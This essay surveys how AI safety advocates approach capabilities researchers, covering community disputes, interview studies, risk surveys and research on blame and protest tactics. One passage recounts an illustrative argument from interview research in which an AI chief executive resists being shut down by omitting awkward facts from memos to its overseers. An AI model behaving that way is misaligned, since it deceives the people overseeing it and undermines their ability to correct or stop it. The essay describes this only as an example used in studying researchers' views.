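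*Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* is a LessWrong post that its author reviewed a year later. The author recalled that, when the post was written, people mostly thought a slowdown was impossible or undesirable, for some good reasons and many that "in hindsight looked pretty dumb". By the time of the review, the author had a more specific plan. Developers would have to show that people could understand the inner workings of new systems reasonably well, and the systems would have to pass safety tests. If enough people became convinced of the danger, the plan would also limit the computing power used to train a model and lower that limit as algorithms improved.

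By 2025 Matthew Barnett, on the other side of the debate, was also complaining about intolerance. He had worked at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and then co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to speed AI up. He wrote on the EA Forum that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than other EA values did, although it rested on uncertain assumptions. He said a prominent EA had called him a "sellout and traitor" on X simply because he had co-founded an AI startup. Commenters identified this person as Elmore.

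One commenter pointed out that Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, so he had not set aside worries about AI for money. He has also put the chance that intelligent life goes completely extinct this century at only around 1%, though that figure may not include futures in which AI survives and humans don't.

Many of the replies supported Barnett against Elmore. One called her tweet "pretty unreasonable" and saw no reason why he shouldn't call himself an effective altruist if he sincerely believed what he said. Marcus Abramovitch objected to calling Elmore prominent, saying that people in EA often treated PauseAI as fringe and that she frequently broke their norms of discussion. Another user found Barnett's defence unpersuasive but thought it deserved a hearing, and asked people not to downvote his comment, which had fallen to −1.

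Barnett's critics argued that founding a company was more than an academic disagreement. One compared the difference to that between letting philosophers argue that existence is bad and letting serial killers act on the idea. Another said Barnett's offence was taking money meant for AI safety and then using the results to accelerate AI. That commenter softened the claim after someone pointed out that Epoch's funders may have wanted to understand AI trends, not necessarily to slow AI down. Barnett denied misusing any donations. He said Mechanize had separate funding and didn't plan to make meaningful use of his earlier work. He also said that nobody owes permanent loyalty to the opinions of a former employer's donors.

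One critic accepted that "traitor" was too strong but called the startup "a betrayal of sorts", because it would damage trust and make it harder for funders to support forecasters with a range of views. That could make it harder for people who favour faster AI to dissent. A funder may prefer to hire a more alarmed forecaster if it worries that one who is relaxed about AI will use the experience to start an AI company.

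Barnett's complaint is almost the reverse of agrippa's, since each thought the community protected the other side. Both relied on their impressions, and opinion had moved in the roughly three years between their posts. Abramovitch's remark that PauseAI's policies were definitely not the majority view doesn't contradict Barnett, since a person can want slower AI and still reject both an indefinite pause and Elmore's way of arguing for it. But Barnett's word "sacred" goes too far, because several commenters defended his good faith, which people don't usually do for someone who attacks their sacred values.

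The rule about tone changed much less than opinions on a slowdown did. In 2022 Byrnes warned against treating researchers as the enemy, and in 2025 people objected when Elmore treated Barnett as an enemy. One commenter said Elmore had intentionally given up significant influence within EA because she found it too constraining. Another said Elmore was happy to burn bridges with EA's funders. This fits Ngo's view that EAs disagreed more about "vibes and culture" than about substance. It also supports part of agrippa's claim, because a rule against hostility restricts people who are outraged by someone's job more than it restricts the person doing that job.

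Anthropic may now be a harder test of EA's openness than OpenAI was in 2022. If Ngo is right that the company is now at the centre of the movement, an EA who attacks it may be attacking friends and possible donors. People do criticise it and its employees on the forums, as Ishual and Bagiński did in 2025, but forum posts don't show how many others, perhaps with a grant application pending, decided not to speak.

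## How AI researchers respond when they are approached

Byrnes and lc disagreed about how capabilities researchers would react to being told their work was dangerous, and neither had much evidence beyond a few conversations. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, gathered more in 2022. Gates also worked with Collin Burns on a study of which writings about AI safety appealed to researchers. All of this evidence is now old. Hobbhahn often opened conversations by asking how good GPT-3 was and where a similar system might be in ten years.

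### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference. The other five were outside recommendations. About two thirds of the 97 worked in universities, and PhD students were the largest group. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes the first eleven interviews made public. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the participants had answered an unsolicited email and were paid.

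Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. Gates illustrated this with an AI chief executive that notices its plans are failing because people keep shutting it down, and so starts to leave awkward facts out of its memos to them.

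At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 researchers said the first argument was valid, and 55 said the same of the second. This count is generous because it includes people who agreed and then changed their minds. Those who disagreed often thought that ordinary testing would catch the problem, or that developers would solve it in the normal course of their work. Seventeen said they worried more about people misusing AI.

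*Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates's later analysis, reports that Gates wrote to 86 researchers five or six months after their interviews, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new in their work.

A reply rate of 95% suggests that the conversations left very little resentment. The other two figures are harder to interpret. Gates asked only whether the interview had a lasting effect, so a researcher who came away less worried could also have said yes. A "new action" could be a change of research topic or something much smaller. There was also no comparison group of researchers who weren't interviewed, and some people may have wanted to be kind to a pleasant interviewer who had paid them.

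Researchers' stated interest was a poor guide to what they later did. During the interviews, 13 people said they might be interested in alignment research, usually if they could learn more or find a specific question to work on. None later reported doing anything new. The 12 people who did had all either turned the idea down or given no answer, so an outreach programme that counted expressions of interest as successes would have missed them all. This may be chance, since only 11 of the 13 answered the later question. If each had the average 15% chance of acting, there would be about a one in six chance that none did.

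Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for anything that would predict which interviews had an effect, and mostly failed. The exception was that researchers who said they had changed their mind during the conversation were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later. Researchers at higher-ranked universities and those whose papers were cited more were more sympathetic to the two arguments. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them probably arose by chance. If leading researchers really are more sympathetic, that is encouraging for lc, who wanted to concentrate on them.

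Gates agreed with Byrnes about manner. Gates compared the interviews to therapy, and thought the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects how open they are to discussion, apart from how persuasive the arguments are. Gates came across as noticeably friendly, knew the subject, and had a post at a well-known university. Gates also worried that young effective altruists saw researchers as a crowd of "influenceable proto-EAs", when established people have worked-out views and need a real dialogue. Gates is an experienced interviewer, so this judgement deserves some weight. But Gates was friendly to everyone, so the interviews can't show how researchers would have responded to a less friendly interviewer.

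### Which texts researchers preferred

Gates's study with Burns, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, comes closer to testing framing. They showed eight short introductions to AI safety to about 28 randomly selected researchers who had written machine learning papers. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They were patient enough to spend about three and a half hours on the whole set.

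The researchers' favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, on how AI systems change qualitatively as they grow. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, another machine learning researcher, came next. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra ranked just above it. Gates and Burns thought highly of Carlsmith's and Cotra's work and noted that effective altruists liked it too. In their comments, the researchers said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted evidence and the views of other AI researchers.

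The texts differed in content as well as tone, so the scores don't show that a calm, technical tone works better. When Gates and Burns posted *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* on LessWrong, one reader pointed out that Steinhardt's series never explicitly claims that AI might cause an existential catastrophe and barely mentions alignment. It may have scored well because it asked readers to accept so little. The same reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish it and carry on with their career as before. Another remarked that an article with nothing about AI risk in it could have won.

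Gates's talk is some evidence against this explanation, because it was about alignment and existential risk throughout and researchers still liked it, perhaps because it described what their own colleagues thought. They knew that Gates had written it and would be paying them, but Gates thought this made little difference because they criticised everything freely. The top two texts also had similar average scores for liking, 5.7 and 5.4, and a reader calculated that a difference that large would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

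Two features of the design make the ranking less reliable. Everyone read the texts in the same order, and Carlsmith's talk came right after Steinhardt's posts, so it may have seemed worse by comparison. The texts also showed their authors' names. One reader suspected that researchers call an argument "speculative" when it comes from a stranger and "deep" when it comes from someone they respect, and proposed repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed important.

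One reader in the discussion thought it might be better to get researchers interested in uncontroversial topics first, so that they would be more receptive to the argument about extinction some months later, or would reach it themselves. This frightened another reader, because the technique would work just as well for a false conclusion. The first replied that he wasn't proposing to say anything untrue, and would be happy for people who thought AI was safe to use the same method on him. Leahy and Gabe would presumably side with the second reader if the person raising those topics kept quiet about what they really feared.

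### What Hobbhahn learned from academics

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, depending on what counts as one, most of them with PhD students. Some were long discussions, and others were brief chats beside a poster titled "AI safety introduction - questions welcome", which Hobbhahn took to two gatherings of European doctoral students.

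People were more open than he had expected. They often knew little about the subject, and some thought AI safety meant fairness, medical AI or self-driving cars. They worried far more about governments and criminals using AI deliberately than about systems with unintended goals. Some taught him things, because university researchers had already written a lot about how to interpret models and make them reliable.

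Most of the researchers strongly disliked alarmism. When Hobbhahn began with the risk of extinction, they took him less seriously and suspected that he wanted attention. When he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what happens inside a model, they became interested. He compared their reaction to extinction risk to his own scepticism when people say that fertiliser will end civilisation, because he can't think how that would happen.

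Hobbhahn clarified this in the comments after a reader pointed out that his poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes". Many of his conversations did get to the topic of extinction, but only after about half an hour. He also thought that explaining that there were plausible arguments for the risk, and that experts were very uncertain, was clearly more persuasive than announcing that everyone was going to die. So he was advising people on when to raise the topic and how confidently to speak about it, and wasn't telling them to hide their views.

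He also stopped trying to convince people. He wrote that a stranger determined to change your mind can feel like a Jehovah's Witness at the door, whereas one who explains why some people are worried leaves you free to draw your own conclusions. The change also made him more willing to listen to criticism.

Hardly any of the academics Hobbhahn spoke to changed what they did, even when they agreed that the problem was serious. Academics need to publish, and they knew that moving into AI safety could harm their careers. They responded best when he suggested work close to their existing research, which Gates's interviewees also wanted. The danger is that researchers will relabel their existing work as safety research. Hobbhahn had seen researchers persuade themselves that whatever they were doing was related to safety, and admitted that he had done it too.

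He thought the conversations still mattered, because even academics who never switch fields review papers, award grants and teach students. He knew of people who had entered AI safety after talking to him. When he reviewed the post later, he had been talking more to lawmakers, journalists and civil society groups, who were much more receptive than the academics. More of them acted on what they heard than he had expected, though still probably fewer than one in ten.

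Hobbhahn compared different approaches, unlike Gates. But he chose which approach to use, and he changed it over several years in which AI improved, he gained experience and safety research became more respectable. These changes could also explain differences in how researchers responded, and he acknowledged most of them. His evidence about seniority is weak too. Professors seemed the most dismissive to him, but he had spoken to only a handful, and Gates found more sympathy among researchers with stronger citation records.

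Even if Hobbhahn is right about alarmism, alarm is different from hostility. Someone can tell a researcher that everybody will probably die without blaming him, or call him a disgrace while thinking the risk is small. Byrnes's prediction was about accusations, whereas Hobbhahn's academics reacted badly to frightening claims, mostly in conversations where nobody accused them of anything.

### What researchers think now

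The people Gates and Hobbhahn spoke to were often hearing the arguments for the first time. That is much less likely today, and several surveys suggest that many researchers now accept at least the premise that AI could be catastrophic.

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the round in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the surveyors removed people they had invited by mistake.

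When the survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The doubling of the median is less dramatic than it sounds. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and if only 51% say 10% or more, a few more people choosing 5% would bring the median back down to 5%. Wording also has a large effect on this group's answers. Respondents saw an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they put the even chance at 2098. The surveyors couldn't fully explain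 the difference.

The survey had a 10% response rate, and researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. In the previous round, most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring about differences in age or country but can't rule out this bias. The surveyors also think the sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at these venues, even though the dispute is mainly about those researchers.

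More direct evidence from the companies is scarce and selective. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released filmed interviews with 12 current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at two of those companies, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed tended to have something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented.

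Nanda's answer shows why agreeing about the danger may not resolve much between researchers and their critics. He says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. If a hostile critic told him that AI might kill everyone, he would already agree. They would still disagree about whether his job makes that outcome more or less likely, which neither the AI Impacts question nor Gates's two arguments covered.

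There is less evidence on whether researchers want AI development to slow down. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, describes an online survey by the publication Cybernews of 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. It ran between 1 and 9 October 2026, and almost 40% of respondents wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. This is probably the same survey, in which case over a tenth wanted development to stop altogether.

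Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, the 40% could easily be nine points too high or too low. The other answers are less gloomy than the headline. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad. Most thought the main dangers came from how people would use AI, as many of Hobbhahn's academics had in 2022. A campaigner who talks only about machines escaping control may therefore still be focusing on a danger that most researchers don't consider the main one.

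A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), went beyond AI researchers. In it, 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought each risk had more than a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. The five risks they put above 10% included environmental harm and unemployment, so these figures aren't comparable with estimates of extinction. The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. The view that developers are responsible for the consequences of their work is not a fringe opinion, though an individual engineer may reasonably think it applies to his employer.

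A 10% estimate is well short of the belief that disaster is probable, which Byrnes thought would justify more directness. The surveys do mean that fewer researchers will find the subject absurd, the reaction Hobbhahn's careful openings were meant to avoid. They provide very little evidence of how researchers react to being blamed.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

To find out whether hostility fails, someone would have to choose researchers at random, approach them with hostility, and compare them with the rest. Social scientists have tested blame on other groups, but there seems to be no such experiment on AI researchers.

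The experimenters could divide a list of capabilities researchers into three groups and send two of them messages with the same evidence, the same estimate of the risk and the same request, such as a half-hour call. One group's message would be courteous, and the other's would tell readers that they were gambling with other people's lives and ought to be ashamed. The third group would receive nothing at first, to show how many researchers change their work without being approached.

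Keeping the content the same would be difficult, because "your work endangers people" is both a factual claim and an accusation. Both messages should therefore say that the work adds to the risk, but only one should condemn the person doing it. This would separate the effect of hostility from that of the friendly bluntness Soares recommends. The experimenters could also vary the request, asking some people in each group to discuss safety research and others to publicly support a ban.

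Replies to the first message would barely test Byrnes's prediction, which is about what happens afterwards. Six months later, a different person who didn't know which message each researcher had received would write politely to offer them all another conversation. If Byrnes is right, fewer of those who received the hostile message would accept. After two years, the experimenters could look up everyone's papers and jobs, which are better measures than asking whether they feel interested.

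To compare courteous and hostile messages, activists would have to count everyone they wrote to, including those who never answered. Suppose each message goes to 100 people. After the courteous one, 80 keep talking and 16 of them change their work, which is 20%. After the hostile one, 40 keep talking and 10 of them change their work, which is 25%. Hostility looks more effective among those who kept talking, but it persuaded 10 people out of 100 instead of 16. An activist who remembers only the conversations that continued could sincerely believe that hostility works better.

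The experiment would need to be much larger than the 2022 studies. If half of the researchers would accept the second conversation after a courteous approach and 40% after a hostile one, the experiment would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Job changes are rarer. If 2% would move to safety work after one message and 1% after the other, each group would need about 2,300 people. AI Impacts found nearly 20,000 email addresses, so an experiment of this size is possible by email, but probably not within the few companies that matter most.

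There is also an ethical problem, since the experimenters would be insulting hundreds of people who hadn't agreed to it. If Byrnes is right, they would also make those people harder for anyone else to reach. The experimenters could instead recruit volunteers willing to receive messages in a range of tones, but people who expect an insult may not react to it as they would to a real one. A milder experiment, such as the proposed one that swaps the authors' names on the same texts, would avoid most of these problems. Gates thought even that probably wasn't feasible, for lack of time, money and access to researchers.

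## What experiments on blame and protest show

Psychologists have studied something close to Byrnes's prediction by asking meat-eaters about vegetarians. Most meat-eaters, like many capabilities researchers now, know that some people think their ordinary behaviour is wrong. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2012) asked participants what words came to mind when they thought of vegetarians, and 47% gave negative ones. The more a participant expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative the words were.

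This link could go in either direction, since someone who already dislikes vegetarians may assume they are smug. Minson and Monin therefore varied the order of the questions in a second study. Some participants said how they expected vegetarians to judge them before rating vegetarians, and others said so afterwards. Those who first said how they expected to be judged gave lower ratings, which suggests that feeling judged causes some of the dislike.

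This happens because moral criticism threatens people's self-image. Most people think they are decent, and a vegetarian's example suggests that they may be doing something wrong several times a day. It is easier to decide that vegetarians are self-righteous and that their opinion doesn't count than to change one's diet or find a flaw in the argument. A researcher who hears that his job endangers everyone can dismiss his critics just as easily, and he has a stronger motive to do so because he has more to give up than a meat eater does.

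Participants in these studies only had to imagine vegetarians judging them, and no vegetarian actually accused them, so courtesy may not prevent resentment. A safety researcher who politely turns down a job at OpenAI may seem to be judging everyone who accepted. Byrnes's gentle approach could therefore provoke some of the defensiveness he wanted to avoid, though an open accusation would presumably provoke more.

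The reasons people give for their choices also seem to affect how others react to them. PsyPost's *Moralistic impressions help explain the reduced social attractiveness of vegetarians and vegans* describes an experiment in which the psychologist De Groeve randomly assigned 412 British meat-eaters to answer questions about meat-eaters, people who eat little meat, vegetarians or vegans. The impression that vegetarians and vegans moralise helped explain why participants found them less attractive as company. The conference poster *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019) compared reactions to vegans who gave different reasons for their diet. Participants expected more reproach from a vegan who spoke of moral duty than from one who spoke of consequences, and liked the former less. Grace believes both "I think this could get people killed" and "you have no right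 to do this". If AI researchers react as these participants did, they may respond better to the first statement.

But these studies measured what people thought of the critic, and someone can dislike vegetarians and still eat less meat. *Planting Seeds*, a Faunalytics study of animal advocacy, found that 41% of people who had encountered such advocacy said it had led them to eat fewer animal products. The figure ranged from 24% for celebrity endorsements to 72% for reading a book about animal suffering. However, people who choose to read such a book are often already worried about animals, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. In the study's experiment, meat-eaters who received educational material intended to buy the same things as meat-eaters in the control group.

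### Whether a receptive manner helps

The best evidence for gentle conversation comes from work on how people disagree. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to recognise language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view, then had government executives discuss contentious policies. Participants thought better of executives whom their partners and the algorithm judged receptive, and preferred them as teammates or advisers. The executives' own ratings of their receptiveness didn't predict these judgements. A campaigner who believes he was friendly may therefore have come across differently.

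The research also covered arguments between Wikipedia editors. According to Braver Angels' *The Right Way to Talk across Divides*, the researchers compared discussions that contained a personal attack with discussions of the same article, of similar length and date, that didn't. More receptive editors were less likely to be attacked, and their opponents tended to become more receptive in return. This wasn't an experiment, and although the discussions compared were about the same subject, polite editors may also choose calmer disputes.

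Finally, Yeomans and colleagues gave some writers a "receptiveness recipe" to follow. Readers found those writers' messages more persuasive and were keener to work with them in future. A reader who calls a message persuasive may not have changed their mind, let alone be ready to change jobs. But the readers' willingness to deal with the writers again supports the part of Byrnes's argument that depends on later conversations.

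At least one experiment has tested the effect of wording on AI researchers, though it had nothing to do with blame. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey, gave respondents one of two definitions of AI safety research and asked how much society should prioritise it. The older definition contrasted safety research with work aimed mainly at making AI more capable, which might have put some respondents on the defensive. Across 1,329 respondents, answers under the two definitions differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which chance easily explains. Overall, 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority than it had. Wording did affect this group's forecasts about jobs, but most of them apparently didn't need careful wording to endorse safety research.

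### Why extreme protest loses supporters

Most research on protest concerns people who watch it or read about it. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff report six experiments. These had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. The paper calls a protest extreme if observers thought it harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments, their support for the cause itself also fell.

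The researchers found that support fell mainly because people stopped identifying with the protesters. People usually support a movement partly because they can see themselves in its members. When they read about a protest they considered immoral, they felt less emotional connection to the protesters and no longer thought of them as people like themselves, so they withdrew their support. This differs from the reaction of Minson and Monin's meat-eaters because the protesters needn't have criticised the observer, so even someone who has never worked in AI can stop identifying with campaigners who block a road.

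Protesters who used extreme tactics lost support even among people who shared their politics. *Activist's Dilemma*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about the research, notes that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic's entrance, and liberals turned against anti-Trump protesters who held up his supporters' cars. The article also counts inflammatory rhetoric among the extreme actions that people tend to find immoral. Telling a visiting researcher that he is worse than Hitler might qualify, though a few people holding signs outside Google DeepMind would hardly do so.

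Activists seem to be bad at predicting how extreme tactics affect popular support. In a pilot study, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use such tactics. The activists thought these tactics would increase popular support. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people who care intensely about a cause tend to assume that everyone else cares nearly as much.

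Researchers disagree about whether dislike of protesters spreads to their cause. The strongest evidence that it does comes from the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, which reports an experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were larger for more extreme protests.

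Other studies found that disruptive protests made people think worse of the protesters without clearly reducing support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in the UK. Blockades and spray paint made participants think worse of the activists than a peaceful rally did, but Nylund found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) also found that people disliked obstructive climate protests but did not become significantly less supportive of the protesters' aims. In The Conversation's *Do radical protests turn the public away from a cause*, a researcher reports the same pattern for protests about racial justice and abortion, among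 British, American and Polish participants.

People report a stronger backlash against disruptive protests than many experiments show. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said disruptive tactics made them less supportive of efforts to address climate change, while 13% said the tactics made them more supportive. But in an experiment, reminding some respondents of such protests didn't change their beliefs about climate change. The two questions weren't identical, and a person can accept the science while turning against a carbon tax. Still, people who say a protest made them less supportive may mostly mean that they disliked the protest.

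Part of the disagreement may come from what participants read. Many experiments describe an invented protest in a few sentences, whereas real news reports also remind readers of the problem being protested. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt reports preliminary results from an experiment with 100 real British news articles about disruptive environmental protests. She and her collaborators compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems. The proportion who called themselves environmentalists fell, as Feinberg and his colleagues would predict, by 5% from a baseline of 54%, but average support for three environmental policies rose by 3% from a baseline of 47%.

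Evidence from Germany also suggests that the attention protests attract can outweigh the annoyance they cause. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes*, compared people who happened to answer a long-running survey just before a climate protest with those who answered just after one. Among 24,535 people, concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after protests. It rose most where it had been low, and they found no group in which it had clearly fallen. The protests included ordinary strikes as well as civil disobedience, so the result supports PauseAI's lawful marches more than Stop AI's blockades.

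AI risk is a newer subject than climate change, so protests about it could do more to help or harm the cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business suggests that extreme action is unlikely to change opinions on a cause people have long argued about. Many voters have no settled view on whether AI could cause human extinction, and a protest may be the first they hear of it. If so, campaigners gain more from the attention, but they also lose more if the protesters seem frightening or absurd.

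### When radicals make moderates look reasonable

Protesters who become unpopular may still help others in their movement. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), the sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" after studying donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He concluded that the more radical black organisations had led white donors to give more to moderate ones. But donations can rise for many reasons, and radicals may appear because a movement is already growing.

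Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, dealt with this problem by inventing the groups. In the first of two experiments, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group whose tactics were either peaceful or radical. In the radical version, the group blocked traffic and poured animals' blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and some of its activists advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Support for the moderates averaged 5.01 on a seven-point scale when the first group was peaceful and 5.25 when it was radical.

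A preregistered experiment with 1,656 people produced a similar result for the climate movement. Support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale after participants read about a radical group that damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants were also somewhat more willing to sign the moderates' petitions or attend their events. Support seems to rise because the contrast makes a group that lobbies and holds peaceful demonstrations look less radical, and therefore easier to identify with.

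Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would have about a 54% chance of supporting the moderates more than a randomly chosen person who hadn't. The radicals lost far more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times the moderates' gain. An activist who cares only about the cause might still accept losing support for their own group to raise support for the moderates.

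Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's aims. An extreme aim, such as ending all use of animal products, had no clear effect on support for the moderates, but it reduced support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53, an even larger drop than radical tactics caused. MIRI combines an extreme aim with peaceful methods. These experiments suggest that its bluntness would neither make moderate regulation look reasonable by contrast nor discredit the people who propose it, though MIRI itself might become less popular, as Duleba expected.

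The contrast effect may also depend on how people learn about the groups. Participants in the American experiments read about one group immediately after the other, which, as Simpson, Willer and Feinberg acknowledge, probably made the contrast sharper than it would be in everyday life. The French experiment found no sign that extreme tactics helped a more moderate climate group. If its participants were split about evenly among the four protests and the control condition, each had about 1,600 people, enough to almost always detect an effect as large as the one in the American experiments. Either the effect is smaller outside the conditions of those experiments, or it doesn't occur everywhere.

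The two experiments in *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, had different results. When 485 people read about a British protest over sustainable catering at a university, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. When 455 people read about an American movement against fracking, a radical flank reduced support for the radicals themselves. In the second experiment, people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. Effective altruists who fear AI may therefore be especially bad people to ask how the public will see a blockade.

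Social Change Lab looked for the effect during a real campaign. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

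The protests probably didn't cause the whole rise. The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time, and Social Change Lab accepts that the summit may have raised support for Friends of the Earth generally. Its estimates imply that growing awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for only about a third of the average increase. Even that third isn't certain, because people who followed the news more closely that week would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and other environmental news. Social Change Lab replies that if general attention to the climate explained the result, awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have been linked to greater support for climate policies, and it wasn't. It also found weak signs of polarisation, as people who already identified little with Friends of the Earth became slightly less supportive of those policies.

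Social Change Lab warns that the effect may work best in large movements, where the public can easily tell radicals from moderates. AI safety is small, and its factions share funders, forums and sometimes speakers. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg expected the benefit to moderates to shrink, or even turn into harm, if opponents convinced the public that the two groups were one. PauseAI was right to condemn the attack on Altman's home, and the condemnation also helped the public tell moderates from radicals, which any benefit to moderates depends on.

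### What pressure does to its targets

A company may give in to protesters to make the trouble stop, even if the public dislikes them. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff called their finding a dilemma because earlier research had found that extreme protest can put effective pressure on institutions.

Animal welfare campaigns offer some evidence about how companies respond to protest. In *Better for Animals*, Animal Charity Evaluators says protests appear to have been important in winning promises from companies around the world to stop using eggs from caged hens, though it is hard to separate their effect from that of everything else the campaigns did. In an earlier report, it described silent protests by the Humane League and Mercy For Animals, which make very specific demands of the companies they target. It estimated that groups like these hold 60 to 100 such protests a year in the United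 States. Three other groups held 300 to 400 between them in 2016, with a typical attendance of about seven.

Animal advocacy protests are often as tiny as PauseAI's. The difference is that animal groups protest repeatedly, and the most disciplined of them ask for something a company can do. They also don't need to change anyone's mind. Switching to cage-free eggs helps hens even if the executive who makes the switch privately thinks that the campaigners are a nuisance and that hens don't suffer much in cages.

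Elmore hopes for this kind of result from AI companies, but she would be asking more of them. A food company can meet the demand by changing suppliers and paying a little extra, and an inspector can check a barn for cages. A pause in training the most capable models would take away much of an AI company's reason for existing, and outsiders can't easily see what it is training. Reluctant compliance is therefore worth less from an AI company than from an egg buyer, unless outsiders can inspect its work. Smaller demands, such as publishing the results of safety tests or letting employees speak freely, are closer to those of the cage-free campaigns.

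Pressure can also reach companies through the people they depend on. Faunalytics' *The Challenges Of Researching Animal Advocacy Protests* says some campaigns seem to have reduced public trust in industries that use animals while making animal protection groups more credible. It also describes an experiment on protests against scientists who experiment on animals, in which public support was higher with peaceful rallies than with a laboratory break-in. The experiment had no comparison group that read about no protest, so the rallies may have increased support or only reduced it less than the break-in did. It also measured only the public's reaction, and the scientists might have reacted very differently to people outside their building.

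That difference matters for capabilities researchers, who are targeted both as individuals and as employees of a targeted company. A company can accept a specific demand without anyone in it admitting wrongdoing. The meat-eaters in Minson and Monin's studies had no such option when they imagined what vegetarians thought of them, and some protected themselves by thinking less of vegetarians. If a campaign asks Anthropic to support a pause on the condition that its rivals do too, Anthropic's researchers can agree without condemning their own careers. Agrippa and Miller want people to condemn those careers, so they would be relying on shame to change researchers' conduct before resentment makes them more resistant to changing it. The cage-free campaigns are weak evidence that shame can do this, because they mostly won by making a purchase inconvenient for a company.

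## Whether pressure drives out the most careful researchers

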